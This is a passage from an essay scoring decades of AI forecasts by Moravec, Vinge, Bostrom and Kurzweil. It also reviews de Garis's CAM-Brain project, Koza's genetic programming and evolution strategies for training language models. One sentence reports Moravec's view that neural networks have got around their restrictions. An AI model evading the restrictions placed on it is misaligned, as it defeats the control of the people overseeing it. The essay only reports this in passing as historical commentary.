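Yudkowsky was mainly arguing against a much newer forecast, made in 2020 by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at a large charitable funder. She estimated a 10% chance of "transformative AI" by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*. Yudkowsky rejected her method and expected AI sooner. He had offered the economist Bryan Caplan even odds on 2030, though not entirely seriously. That year is within two years of the date Moravec gave in 1988 for human equivalence.

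### How Moravec revised his dates

Platt, who had warned Vinge about sliding deadlines, later profiled Moravec for *Wired*. The profile, *Superhumanism* (Platt, 1995), set out a series of stages: universal robots capable of complex operations by 2010, fully conscious machines by 2030 and robots with human-level intelligence by 2040. The last date matches the end of the timetable in Moravec's 1993 paper.

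In 1988 Moravec said intelligent robots were forty years away, and in 1998 he was still saying forty years. Carlo Bertocchini, who ran a website about robot books, challenged him on this in November 1998. In *Interview with Hans Moravec* (1998), Bertocchini asked whether intelligent robots would turn out like fusion power, which always seems to be thirty years away. Moravec replied that fusion now seemed only ten years away. Fusion did not supply power by 2008, so his optimism about technology extended beyond his own field.

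Moravec had a better argument for intelligence. Nobody had seen controlled fusion on a small scale in nature, so it might be impossibly difficult, but every human being is proof that a few kilograms of matter can think. Evolution had produced human intelligence in about a billion small steps, and Moravec thought engineers were retracing those steps ten million times faster. This argument supports the claim that human-level AI is possible, but it gives much weaker support for the date, which depends on machines going through the later stages as smoothly as the earlier ones.

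Moravec's date for human equivalence had moved from 2028 to about 2038, if "human equivalence" in his 1988 book referred to intelligence. His forecast of a robot colleague in "half a century" had not changed. Bertocchini had compared the earlier of the two dates in the 1988 book with the only date in the new one, and Moravec did not correct him.

After 1988, Moravec raised his estimate of the brain's computing power from 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ operations per second and lowered the expected price of a robot's computer from $10,000 to $1,000. A dollar therefore had to buy a hundred times as much computing as before, which takes 6.6 more doublings, or ten years at 18 months each. Yet he predicted sufficient computing power by about 2025, five years earlier than in his 1988 book, because computers had recently been improving faster.

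So in 1998 he expected the hardware about thirteen years before the humanlike robot, because he allowed ten years for each stage of development, from a robot like a lizard to ones like a mouse, a monkey and finally a human. He called this pace leisurely, since in evolution each step had taken about half as long as the one before, and said he had become conservative in his old age. If the lizard came in 2010 and the next three steps took ten, five and two and a half years, the humanlike robot would arrive in 2027 or 2028. That fits his remark that "vigorous young developers" might need less than thirty years, while he would probably need forty.

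Moravec said he would recalibrate again in another ten years. His article *Rise of the Robots*, in a 2008 Scientific American special report, predicted that robot brains would rival human intelligence by 2050. That date was about twelve years later than the one he had given Bertocchini.

### Bostrom's case and Kurzweil's date

Bostrom was the most careful of these forecasters about how sure he was, though readers had to notice his exact wording to see it. He wrote that hardware for human-level AI would "likely exist" by 2025, but only that it was "not implausible" that neuroscientists would understand enough of the brain within 15 years. He outlined a "case for" superintelligence in the first third of the century, which someone who read only the abstract could easily mistake for a prediction.

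Bostrom removed the ambiguity with his 2008 postscript, but "less than 50%" is still hard to score because it could reflect a private estimate of 45% or 2%. If superintelligence arrived in 2032, 45% would look respectable but 2% would not. If it has not arrived by the end of 2033, he will have been on the right side of 50%, even though many people cite his paper as an optimistic forecast.

His deadline also assumes a short gap between human-level AI and superintelligence. He argued that even if nobody improved the program, faster chips would let the same AI think twice as fast after 18 months. After a few more doublings it would be a "weak superintelligence", with human abilities but much greater speed. New AIs could also skip training by copying what an earlier one had learned.

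Speed alone would not satisfy Bostrom's main definition of superintelligence. Vinge had also distinguished speed from intelligence, asking whether a dog's mind running very fast would gain any human insight from a thousand years of living. Both men thus allowed for a machine that is superhuman in speed but falls far short in other ways.

Vinge's definition could include a network and its users, but Bostrom's excluded companies and the scientific community, partly because nobody can hold a real-time conversation with "the scientific community". If thousands of people and AI programs had together solved a problem that no individual could, Vinge might have counted it, but Bostrom would not have.

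Kurzweil gave the most exact date, 2029, but he expected two different things by then, human-level intelligence and machines that people largely believe are conscious. A machine could match people at every mental task while most of them still regarded it as a tool, or it could convince them it was conscious without being especially capable.

### Moravec's own verdict in 2026

Moravec gave a journalist an interview in April 2026, after many years of refusing. Huxiu's *40年前他最早预测对了AI的发展，最近他终于又说话了* (2026), a Chinese account of the interview, reports that he thought AI was broadly on the course he had predicted and would not take much longer. He gave no new date.

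Moravec admitted that the method had surprised him. He had expected advanced AI to consist of modules that people designed for particular abilities, with rules about what it could and could not do. Geoffrey Hinton had worked on neural networks down the corridor from him at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1980s, but Moravec had not taken them seriously. He compared them to a cargo cult, in which people build a bamboo control tower and wait for aeroplanes to land. He thought that copying the outward form of a brain nobody understood should not have worked. He was astonished when ChatGPT passed the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in a written conversation.

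He had also lost his confidence about controlling such machines. In 1998 he thought people could make robots "tame" by giving them a basic motivation to support humanity. By 2026 he had seen neural networks get around their restrictions and doubted that this approach would work very well.

In *30 Questions for Hans Moravec* (2026), prepared for the interview, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern called the 1988 forecast of 10¹³ ops for about $1,000 by the 2030s remarkably accurate. If anything, the forecast was too cautious, because a graphics card in early 2025 delivered five times as many ops per $1,000 with 32-bit numbers. Gwern also asked whether human-level AI by about 2040 was ahead of, behind or on schedule.

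How accurate the forecasts were depends largely on whether a human-level machine needs a body. In mathematics and programming, AI systems can now do work that only specialists could do a few years ago, and they do a growing share of AI research. Robots are much further behind. In one of his questions, Gwern contrasts language models that write, code and reason well with robots that remain "confined to the factory". Longreads' *Kicking Robots* (2025) reports that Marc Theermann, chief strategy officer of the robot maker Boston Dynamics, said he was unsure whether the company even believed in humanoid robots in the home in the foreseeable future.

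Moravec's timetable put these abilities in the opposite order, with robots mastering perception and movement first and reasoning only in the last stage, after 2030. His own explanation of why reasoning might be the easier part for a machine fits what happened better than his timetable does. He argued that seeing and moving had evolved over hundreds of millions of years, while rational thought was perhaps less than a hundred thousand years old and people were not very good at it.

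The smaller forecasts about robots have mixed results. In 1998 he thought mass-market utility robots were about five years away, and robot vacuum cleaners were on sale by 2002. But in 2026 he told his interviewer that his latest one was the first to do what he had hoped for in the 1980s. The universal robots forecast for 2010 in Platt's profile, meant to do many kinds of work, did not arrive on time.

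### Which forecasts have failed and which are open

| Forecast | What has to happen | Deadline | Standing in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vinge, 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years | 2023 | Failed, unless people working with computers count |
| Vinge, 1993 and 2010 | The same event, with a stricter description in 2010 | 2030 | Open |
| Moravec, 1988 | Human equivalence in machines | 2028 | Open |
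| Moravec, 1988 | A robot that reasons better than people and perceives and moves about as well | About 2038 | Open |
| Moravec, in Platt's 1995 profile | Universal robots capable of complex operations | 2010 | Failed |
| Moravec, in Platt's 1995 profile | Robots with human-level intelligence | 2040 | Open |
| Moravec, 1998 | Mass-market utility robots | About 2003 | Met, by simple vacuum cleaners |
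| Moravec, 1998 | Humanlike robots | About 2038, or before 2028 with younger developers | Open |
| Moravec, 2008 | Robot brains that rival human intelligence | 2050 | Open |
| Bostrom, 1997 | A case for superintelligence, which he thought less than 50% likely in 2008 | 2033 | Open |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | Human-level intelligence, and machines that people largely believe are conscious | 2029 | Open |

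Some of the open forecasts are closer to coming true than others. Moravec's 2028 date looks plausible for a machine that thinks but has no body. His robot colleague needs hands and eyes about as good as a person's, and the failure of the 2010 milestone gives more reason to doubt that it will be ready by 2038. Bostrom's superintelligence needs no body, but it must be much smarter than the best people at practically everything, including social skills and general wisdom.

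Whether Vinge's forecast of greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030 was too late, correct or is still undecided depends on the definition. In 1993 he remarked that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get top marks on any written intelligence test in existence. If such a pair counts, greater-than-human intelligence existed twelve years before his earliest date. If the phrase means a computer that beats nearly everybody at hard written problems in mathematics and programming, it arrived well within the range. By his 2010 description, a machine must surpass people in every intellectual and creative dimension, and the forecast is undecided because no such machine exists yet and the range has four years left.

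## The project to evolve a billion-neuron artificial brain by 2001

Unlike most forecasters of the 1990s, de Garis made predictions about his own project, CAM-Brain, which he started at ATR in 1993. He put the goal of a billion neurons in the title of his 1996 paper and the year 2001 in one of its headings. The plans and results that he and his colleagues published along the way show which parts of the forecast failed and when.

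The idea came from de Garis's doctoral work, in which he evolved small neural networks to control a simulated four-legged animal called Lizzy. Separate networks made it walk, turn, peck at food and mate, while others detected prey and predators and switched between behaviours. He recalled that virtually all his attempts to evolve a network succeeded. But each extra network slowed the animal on his Macintosh's screen, and de Garis and Korkin (2001), in *An artificial brain*, put the practical limit at about a dozen networks. De Garis wanted a robot kitten with a thousand behaviours, so he decided he needed much faster hardware.

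### How a circuit grew

CAM stands for cellular automata machine. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells, each in one of several states. All the cells update together at each clock tick, and each cell's new state depends only on its own state and those of its neighbours. Under one of de Garis's rules, for example, a cell in state 1 changes to state 5 if the cell on its left is in state 5 and its other three neighbours are in state 2. This moves a signal one step to the right.

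To grow a circuit, the program starts with a short trail of cells and sends a sequence of growth signals along it. This sequence is the chromosome. When a signal reaches the end of the trail, the trail extends, turns or splits, depending on the kind of signal. As the trails spread through the grid, they form a synapse wherever the right kinds meet. The finished trails act as the fibres that carry signals between neurons.

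The program then tests the circuit by sending neural signals through it. A signal weakens as it travels from a synapse to the receiving neuron, so the length of trail between them acts as a weight. The program scores the circuit on how close its output comes to what the experimenter wants, then breeds the next generation from the chromosomes with the best scores.

Only the growth signals evolved, while de Garis wrote the rules for the cells by hand. The two-dimensional version needed more than 11,000 rules. Trails could collide in so many ways that he feared the work would take years, until he confined them to a coarser grid. He expected the three-dimensional version to need about 150,000 rules, and by April 1996 he had more than 160,000. This was a lot of handwork for a bottom-up method, although the rules described only how circuits grow and carry signals. Unlike the sentences the Cyc team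 was entering, they contained no knowledge about the world.

### The calculation behind the deadline

De Garis based his timetable on a circuit of four neurons. An ordinary workstation took 6.6 minutes to grow and test one, so a run with 10 chromosomes and 100 generations would take 4.6 days. MIT's CAM-8, a computer built for cellular automata, could update 200 million cells a second and would need 50 seconds. He calculated that ten of these machines could evolve a thousand neurons in 3.5 hours and a million in five months.

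He then assumed that the speed and density of electronics would each double every two years for eight years, a 16-fold increase in each. A 2001 machine would therefore be 16 × 16 = 256 times as fast as the CAM-8. Ten such machines would evolve a billion neurons in 19 months, and a hundred would take two months.

De Garis wrote this in December 1995, when at most six of the project's eight years were left. Six years allow three doublings, which would make the machines only 64 times as fast and stretch the 19 months to more than six years.

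A more serious problem is that he used 10 chromosomes and 100 generations for every size of circuit, from four neurons to a billion. He allowed for testing time growing roughly in proportion to circuit size, but he gave no reason to expect that evolution would find a good circuit in the same number of attempts when the circuit was 250 million times as large and its task was much harder. He called his figures lower bounds and said they left out time for human thought and for evolving a brain in stages.

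His early tests of larger circuits did not address this problem. In one, he scored three-dimensional circuits on how many synapses they formed, and found that doubling the space roughly doubled the number of synapses. He called this test crucial and wrote that a bad result would have put the whole project in doubt, but a circuit can have many synapses without doing anything useful. He also grew 100,000 neurons on the CAM-8, printed them on an eight-square-metre poster and referred to a "100,000-neuron artificial brain", but he reported no task that it performed.

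### From a billion neurons to 75 million

De Garis could not put so many rules directly into fast electronic circuits, so in 1996 his group designed a simpler model. Each cell is blank, a neuron, part of an axon (a fibre that carries signals away from a neuron) or part of a dendrite (a fibre that brings signals in). The chromosome gives every cell six bits, one for each face, which steer the growth. A signal is a single bit, so each tick has either a spike or nothing. A neuron adds or subtracts one for each spike that arrives, and fires when its total passes a threshold, usually two.

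Michael Korkin's company Genobyte, in Colorado, built the CAM-Brain Machine to run this model on 72 reprogrammable chips. In *ATR's "CAM-Brain Machine" (CBM) and Artificial Brains*, de Garis, Korkin and Shimohara (2000) expected the machine to take about a second to evolve a module, a separate circuit of up to 1,152 neurons. The same job took the CAM-8 up to 69 minutes. They expected the chips to then run thousands of modules in turn, fast enough to control a robot.

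The hardware was faster than de Garis had forecast, although its cells were much simpler than the ones he had planned. His calculation implied a machine that could update 51 billion cells a second in 2001. *CoDi Technique* (Buller, Chodakowski and colleagues, 1999) reports that the CAM-Brain Machine could update 131 billion a second in 1999.

The number of neurons still fell far short of the target. In December 1998, de Garis and colleagues expected at most 40 million in 1999 and added that a billion was "still reachable if we really want". By November 1999 the machine could hold 64,640 modules, or 74.5 million neurons, about a thirteenth of the target.

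Even this figure is only the number of neurons the machine could store. The chips held one module at a time, loading it from memory, running it briefly and saving its output before moving on to the next. When the designers raised the maximum from 32,768 modules to 64,640, they added no chips, and the rate at which each cell could pass on data fell from 288 bits a second to about 120.

The new model also packed neurons much more tightly. De Garis had based his timetable on 25,000 cells per neuron in three dimensions, while the new machine could use as few as 12. At the old spacing, the machine would have held about 36,000 neurons instead of 75 million.

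*Robotic Brains Brewing At Academic, R&D Labs* (Bioprocess Online, 1999) compared the project's planned 40 million neurons with the few hundred that most other AI specialists were using. This made the project look far ahead of the field, but the machine was unfinished and the other networks already worked. Comparing one evolved module with those networks would have been fairer.

### What the evolved modules could do

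The team first evolved modules in software that simulated the machine. One was meant to compute "exclusive or", firing only when exactly one of its two inputs was on. After about 20 generations it gave the right output at 240 of 256 ticks, and most of the errors came from the time signals took to cross the module. Another was a timer that output 30 zeros, then 20 ones, then 20 zeros. It reached a perfect score in about 150 generations, and in about 50 once the team packed in more neurons.

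De Garis and colleagues were proudest of a motion-detecting module, which they compared to cells in a cat's visual system. Over 90 ticks, it produced 35 more spikes when a line moved down a 12-by-12 grid than when random points lit up. They reported no test with a line moving in another direction, so the module may have responded to any regular pattern.

Buller and colleagues had stronger evidence for a memory unit that started firing after a burst of spikes at one input and stopped after a burst at another. It got a perfect score on 32 examples that they had not used to evolve it. A burst of three spikes also worked, though they had evolved the unit with bursts of four.

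De Garis and Korkin found that a module could follow a target curve fairly well only for a limited time. They proposed dividing a long movement into slices and evolving a module for each, but the kitten would then need more modules for longer movements.

Research on the finished machine began in December 1999, and in 2001, the deadline year, the team was still testing single modules. De Garis, Buller and colleagues (2001), in *Initial evolvability experiments on the CAM-brain machines (CBMs)*, measured the "evolvability" of modules of about 1,000 neurons, meaning how well they evolved on the hardware itself. A run with 100 chromosomes and 100 generations took a few seconds, so the promised speed was roughly right. They wrote that evolvability had to be adequate before anyone could build a brain from many modules, and De Garis, De Penning and colleagues (2001) set the same condition in *Early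 experiments on the CAM-Brain Machine (CBM)*.

### Joining the modules

The plan left the overall design of the brain to people rather than evolution. They would decide what each module should do, write a test for it and specify its connections to the others. De Garis and Korkin estimated that 16 people would need two years to specify all 64,000 modules, at half an hour of thought per module. The estimate covered only the time to specify the modules, and nobody knew whether so many would work together.

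In January 1999 de Garis told a reporter that his task for the year was to design brain architectures, starting with one module and going up to 32,000. He expected a robot kitten to be running around within a couple of years (Bashor, 1999, *Robot To Demonstrate Evolvable Neural Network Hardware*). He would count it as a success if it could amuse an average person for half an hour. This is a clearer test than a neuron count, because a brain's size doesn't determine whether it passes.

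Two months later, *Building Artificial Brains* (Sean McLennan, 1999), a student paper for a course on hope and hype in AI, reported that the kitten did not yet exist as a physical robot. The team had evolved movements such as walking, bowing and stretching, but only for a simple model made of blocks, and had started from approximate values chosen by hand. McLennan also noticed a contradiction in the plan. De Garis thought a module of 1,000 neurons was too complex for people to design, yet he expected people to design a brain made of 32,000 such modules.

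McLennan nevertheless judged that the group was not far behind schedule and might finish the kitten by 2001. The machine was nearly ready and the modules worked, so most of the visible milestones looked good, but the hardest step had no milestone until the end of the project.

A year later, de Garis had made little progress on that step. In *Re*, a February 2000 email to someone who had asked about the project, he called putting 64,000 modules together "my biggest challenge". He wrote that the machine had only just started working and that he had no experience yet of what many modules could do together.

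### How the project ended

De Garis moved that month to Starlab, a research laboratory in Brussels, which bought a CAM-Brain Machine for $500,000. His 1997 paper *MAXIMIZING EVOLUTION SPEED & CAM-BRAIN MACHINE* had forecast that further machines would cost about $70,000 each.

In a mailing-list post titled *the exciting and dismal life of Hugo de Garis*, the writer Damien Broderick (2002) passed on de Garis's account of what followed. By that account, the machine arrived in the summer of 2000, but the building had poor air conditioning and the power often failed when someone switched the machine on. De Garis thought this convinced Starlab's chief executive that the machine was a dud. It worked well after the laboratory moved to a larger building, but Starlab had not paid the full price. The colleague who had designed the hardware then switched it off over the internet.

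De Garis hoped that a loan would settle the debt, but Starlab went bankrupt in mid-2001. He had seen the machine running for only about a month. He believed that the other three machines, in Japan, the United States and elsewhere in Europe, were mostly unused.

This is one side of a dispute, since de Garis had invested $100,000 of his own money in Starlab and blamed both men for the project's end. Still, the unpaid bill and the bankruptcy explain well why work on the Starlab machine stopped in 2001, but not why the team had cut its target from a billion neurons to 40 million two and a half years earlier.

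| Date of forecast | What de Garis expected | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | An artificial brain of a billion neurons | 2001 | Room for about 75 million, but no working brain |
| 1995 | A machine that updates 51 billion cells a second | 2001 | 131 billion by 1999, with simpler cells |
| 1995 | Brain building as one of the world's top industries | About 2015 | Did not happen |
| 1997 | More machines at about $70,000 each | 1998 | Starlab's machine cost $500,000 in 2000 |
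| 1999 | Brain designs with up to 32,000 modules | End of 1999 | No experience of joining many modules by February 2000 |
| 1999 | A robot kitten controlled by an evolved brain | About 2001 | The project ended without one |

### Was the idea sound?

De Garis wrote in 2002 that the basic idea "remains very valid" and that an artificial brain could have existed in 2001 or 2002. He now expected it a few years later, once he had found money for a second machine. His view has some support, since his modules did evolve within seconds and about a dozen networks had worked together in Lizzy. The project ended before anyone had tried to combine thousands, so no failed experiment had refuted him.

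But he had no successful experiment either. To build a brain by 2002, the team would have had to go from testing single modules to connecting tens of thousands of them in about a year. The quick evolution of a timer and the success of a dozen networks are not good evidence that this would work, because each new module can disturb the ones it connects to, and testing a module on its own will not reveal that.

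CAM-Brain is also only one design. De Garis and colleagues acknowledged that its one-bit signals, which the team chose so that the model would fit on the chips, may have limited what could evolve. Its failure is therefore weak evidence about genetic algorithms in general, whose limits are better judged from theory and from many experiments. It is much stronger evidence against the timetable, because de Garis had said what hardware he needed and got a faster machine early, but the project still did not produce the brain.

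His later choices are further evidence, because Starlab's debts did not force them on him. In the same 2002 message in which he defended the idea, he reported that his group had turned to quantum algorithms and no longer spoke of evolving neural networks. He predicted that quantum computing would largely make evolutionary methods redundant. Yet he also kept studying how much one evolved module could do, this time for a second-generation machine, in *Evolvability limits* (de Garis, 2002). *MULTI-MOD* (de Garis and Batty, 2004) then presented software to run 10,000 evolved modules on an ordinary PC.

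De Garis tried again on a larger scale at Xiamen University in China, with about 20 people and a budget of 10 million yuan for 2008 to 2011. *The China Brain Project* (de Garis, Chen and Goertzel, 2011) describes another plan to evolve tens of thousands of modules and have people connect them. The team no longer needed special hardware, because a commercial computer could evolve a module in seconds. But they gave up on evolving modules to move the robot after seeing how well the manufacturer's software did it. Walking was the first behaviour de Garis had evolved, in a pair of simulated stick legs before Lizzy, and the kitten was supposed to show evolved movement to the public. Computers have become far more powerful since then, but no useful brain made of tens of thousands of evolved modules has appeared.

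In 1999 Buller and colleagues acknowledged that networks trained by backpropagation could read handwriting, drive cars and make medical diagnoses, while their own modules could do little more than turn a frequency into a delay or store one bit. They answered that the Wright brothers' aeroplane had also looked poor beside a train. They expected the modules to overtake backpropagation mainly because they thought people could keep adding more modules almost without limit. Instead, people managed to scale up the networks trained by backpropagation, which are the basis of today's language models.

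## Genetic algorithms in theory and in later experiments

Like de Garis, John Koza counted on faster machines to make evolution work. Koza, a computer scientist at Stanford, evolved computer programs instead of neural circuits. In *Human-competitive results produced by genetic programming*, Koza (2010) forecast that a job that had taken 80 hours would take about 48 minutes ten years later and 48 seconds ten years after that. He expected this speedup to produce a growing number of results as good as those of human engineers, and more complex ones. He assumed that computing power doubles every 18 months, or grows about a hundredfold in ten years, so the second figure should be about 29 seconds.

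### Koza's invention machine

Koza's method, genetic programming, works like a genetic algorithm, but the candidates are programs or designs that can grow. The user supplies the parts and a fitness test. One run evolved a filter, a circuit that passes low frequencies and blocks high ones. The best design in the random first generation had one working part, a capacitor. The final design was a ladder with seven capacitors and seven coils, and it infringed George Campbell's 1917 patent.

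In the 1990s Koza hoped that genetic programming would become an "invention machine". His co-author David Andre predicted in Salon's *Software that writes software* (1999) that within five to ten years there would be many more examples of it helping to invent or design products that people use and buy. Koza's group wrote in a paper listed in *John R. Koza—List Of Publications—2000* that the method was "on the threshold of routinely producing human-competitive results".

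By 2010 Koza knew of 76 such results. About 30 date from 1994 to 2000 and the rest from the next nine years, so the yearly number rose from roughly four to five, while computers became about 60 times as powerful at the rate of growth he assumed. The standard was also generous, since a result could qualify by matching an old patent or by finishing mid-table in a robot soccer contest. But some of the designs were improvements. Popular Science (2006) described an evolved eyepiece with a field of view ten degrees wider than the 55 degrees of a competing human design.

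Andre's forecast is harder to score. *Origin of the Patents* (MIT Technology Review, 2001) reported that researchers had used the method in a few high-end engineering applications. Koza's later list includes an antenna for a NASA spacecraft but has no count of products on sale.

Koza also recorded what his own group got from each of its computers.

| Computer | Years | Speed relative to the first | Human-competitive results |
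|---|---|---|---|
| One Lisp workstation | 1987–1994 | 1 | 0 |
| 64 transputers | 1994–1997 | 9 | 2 |
| 64-node Parsytec machine | 1995–2000 | 204 | 12 |
| 70 Alpha processors | 1999–2001 | 1,481 | 2 |
| 1,000 Pentium II processors | 2000–2002 | 13,900 | 12 |

The Pentiums were 68 times as fast as the Parsytec machine and produced the same number of results in less time. Koza put more weight on the quality of the results. His group had gone from solving toy problems to reproducing inventions patented in the twentieth century, then ones patented in the twenty-first, and then to creating two new inventions that earned a patent after a run of almost 29 days. But each step took about ten times as much computing. If that pattern held, steady progress would require exponential growth in computing power.

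The hardware half of Koza's 2010 forecast roughly came true. The 80-hour job took about 10¹⁷ processor cycles, and an RTX 5090 graphics card can do that many 32-bit operations in 17 minutes, although such cards are poorly suited to circuit simulators. Koza gave no number for the growing flow of results he predicted. A stream of new algorithms and mathematical constructions did arrive in the 2020s, but it came from systems in which a language model writes the mutations, which his forecast did not include.

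### One score or a million corrections

A genetic algorithm learns very little from each test because it receives only one score for the whole candidate, with no indication of which parts were good. Backpropagation, by contrast, computes a separate correction for every weight.

Backpropagation computes a correction for every weight in a network by running the network once and then making a backward pass, which takes about twice as much computing as the run. In a network with a million weights, finding those corrections by trial would take a million and one runs: one with the network unchanged, and one for each weight with only that weight changed slightly. Each step of training would therefore take more than 300,000 times as much computing as it does with backpropagation.

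Evolution can work with less, because it can change all the weights at once and test whether the network improves. But with a million weights, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to the best one. The cosine of the angle between them is typically about 1/√1,000,000, or a thousandth. Half of all small mutations make the network worse, and a typical good one helps about a thousandth as much as a backpropagation step of the same length.

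Averaging many mutations does better. An evolution strategy, a relative of the genetic algorithm, tests *N* random mutations of one parent and moves the parent by their average, weighted by their scores. For a network with *d* weights and small mutations, the overlap with the best direction is then about

√(*N* ÷ (*N* + *d*)).

With a million weights, 100 mutations give an overlap of 0.01, 10,000 give 0.1 and a million give 0.7. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) proved in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* that as networks grow, the expected update approaches the gradient, the set of corrections that backpropagation calculates, provided the mutations shrink fast enough. Under these conditions, an evolution strategy gives a noisy estimate of the gradient, which backpropagation computes directly.

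Evolution's disadvantage against backpropagation is smaller in some cases. Evolution needs only a score for each network, whereas backpropagation needs a smooth chain of calculations from the weights to the error. When the work is split across machines, evolution lets them exchange single numbers instead of the whole sets of corrections that backpropagation requires. And if many different changes would improve a network, a random search can make progress without finding the best one.

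### What it would cost to repeat natural evolution

Moravec estimated that evolution involved at most 10¹⁸ survival experiments, but he did not estimate how much computing each one would require. In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) estimated this by counting neurons, because a program that evolves intelligence would probably have to let each candidate brain develop and learn before scoring it.

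They started from 10¹⁹ insects alive at any time and gave each one the 10⁵ neurons of a fruit fly, which is generous for most insects. Other animals raise the total to perhaps 10²⁵ neurons. Nervous systems are less than a billion years old, so a computer that repeats their history in one year must run a billion times faster than life. With a very simple model of a neuron, at 1,000 operations per second, the requirement is

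10²⁵ × 10³ × 10⁹ = 10³⁷ operations per second.

More detailed models need up to ten million times as much computation, and models that treat groups of neurons together might need a thousandth as much. Shulman and Bostrom gave a range of 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ operations per second. Their inputs give 10³⁴ at the lower end, so the published minimum seems to be a thousand times too low.

Cotra's 2020 report also estimated a total of about 10⁴¹ operations for evolution. Spread over one year, that is 3 × 10³³ per second, close to the corrected minimum.

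| Hardware | Operations per second | Times too slow for 10³¹ | Times too slow for Cotra's estimate | Times too slow for 10⁴⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest computer of December 1997 | 1.5 × 10¹² | 7 × 10¹⁸ | 2 × 10²¹ | 7 × 10³¹ |
| LineShine, fastest in November 2026 | 2.2 × 10¹⁸ | 5 × 10¹² | 1 × 10¹⁵ | 5 × 10²⁵ |
| All AI chips, counted as 15 million H100s | 1.5 × 10²² | 7 × 10⁸ | 2 × 10¹¹ | 7 × 10²¹ |

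The last row is for every AI chip in the world working together to repeat evolution, using 16-bit arithmetic. By Cotra's estimate, this would still take 200 billion years. Repeating evolution by brute force was therefore impossible in the 1990s and still is.

An engineer would not have to repeat all of evolution, though. Much of natural selection acted on traits other than intelligence, such as immune systems that compete with parasites. Mutations that had always been lethal kept recurring, and selection often worked against intelligence because large brains use a lot of energy. An engineer could select for intelligence directly, with tests that get harder by small steps, and could use simple artificial worlds. Shulman and Bostrom thought the savings might be a factor of 10⁵, 10¹⁰ or 10²⁵ and saw no good way to choose, although feasibility depends on which is right. A saving of 10¹⁰ would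 bring their published minimum within reach of today's AI chips, but their maximum would still be nearly a trillion times too high.

Simulating bodies and surroundings would take computation beyond this estimate, which also assumes that evolution on Earth was not extraordinarily lucky. Intelligent observers would find that evolution produced their ancestors even if it succeeded on only one planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, so their existence is poor evidence that a second attempt of the same size would work. Shulman and Bostrom found that the strength of this objection depends on unsettled questions about how to reason from one's own existence. They still thought the evolutionary record made human-level AI somewhat more credible.

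Writing in The Conversation, Bostrom described genetic algorithms as a path on which massive hardware could partly replace mathematical insight. He considered this path undesirable because people could succeed without understanding what they were building, which was the reason de Garis had liked it.

### Evolving the weights of neural networks

For a long time, researchers evolved only small networks. In 2017 Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI applied an evolution strategy to deep networks that controlled simulated bodies and played video games. According to *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025), this strategy performed about as well as the usual method, reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards for its actions. The same year, researchers at Uber used a genetic algorithm with mutation but no crossover on networks of up to about four million weights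 and got encouraging results. Both teams saved memory by storing only the random seed for each mutation, a single number from which a computer could recreate millions of random changes.

Another Uber team used an evolution strategy on an image-recognition network with about three million weights. With a large enough population, the strategy could approximate the performance of ordinary gradient training. This fits the theory, including the need for a large population. Accounts of the population sizes differ. Sarkar and colleagues put the largest population in the OpenAI work at 1,440, while Qiu and colleagues write that the earlier teams used 10,000 or more.

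Qiu and colleagues then improved language models with up to eight billion weights using only 30 mutations per generation. This looks hopeless in theory, because by the formula above, the overlap with the best direction would be less than a ten-thousandth. The task was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, for example 100 × (6 + 3) + 50 = 950. They compared their method with PPO and GRPO, two common forms of reinforcement learning.

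| Model | Correct before tuning | PPO | GRPO, best version | Evolution strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion weights | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 14.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | 10.0% | 20.1% | 32.5% | 60.5% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 31.2% | 55.1% | 54.2% | 66.8% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 8.1% | 42.8% | 51.3% | 61.2% |

The evolution strategy won on all seven models tested. The researchers used one group of settings for it but tuned the settings for reinforcement learning separately for each model, so the comparison was not set up to favor the evolution strategy, although they tested only one puzzle and were evaluating their own method. The comparison with reinforcement learning also matters, because in Countdown that method too gets only one score for a whole answer and has to estimate which words earned it. Backpropagation then loses much of its advantage, since the corrections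 it calculates are only as good as that estimate. The most likely reason that 30 mutations are enough is that a trained model already has most of the ability it needs, so many different small changes can bring it out.

Sarkar and colleagues reduced the computation needed for large populations. A layer that joins 4,096 units to 4,096 others has 16.8 million weights, and an ordinary evolution strategy needs a new random number for each. Their method, EGGROLL, draws two lists of 4,096 random numbers and multiplies each number in one by each number in the other to make a mutation of the whole layer. Each mutation can take only a limited form, but the average of many is not limited in this way. For models with billions of weights and large populations, this made training about a hundred times faster. On a model with 14 billion weights, 12 hours of tuning on 32 graphics processors raised the score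 on a 2025 mathematics competition from 7% to 33%, but on another only from 11% to 13%.

They also trained a small language model from random weights, which is much closer to what people hoped for in the 1990s. It predicted text one character at a time and used only 8-bit whole numbers, which make ordinary backpropagation awkward. With a population of 1,048,576, its error was 3.40 bits per character, against 3.58 for a conventional network of the same depth and width that they trained by backpropagation. Evolving the model took about 180 times as many hours of computing. The comparison also somewhat overstates evolution's advantage, since the two networks had different designs and the conventional one used a plain form of gradient training. With a population of two, the evolved model did much worse.

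Kaya and Hashemi (2026) used a simplified model in *EGGROLL, Unrolled* to calculate that the crude mutations add only about 0.1% to the random error of the update for layers 4,096 units wide. They also cut the number of tests per mutation from two to one. Given equal time, their version beat EGGROLL in 11 of 14 tuning experiments and never did significantly worse.

Evolution has a clearer advantage where no usable gradient exists. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) describes one such case, in which the score comes from comparing a model's direct answer with its separate statement about whether it knows the answer. Training on individual examples does not easily capture a relationship between two outputs, but an evolution strategy can score them together.

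### Language models that write the mutations

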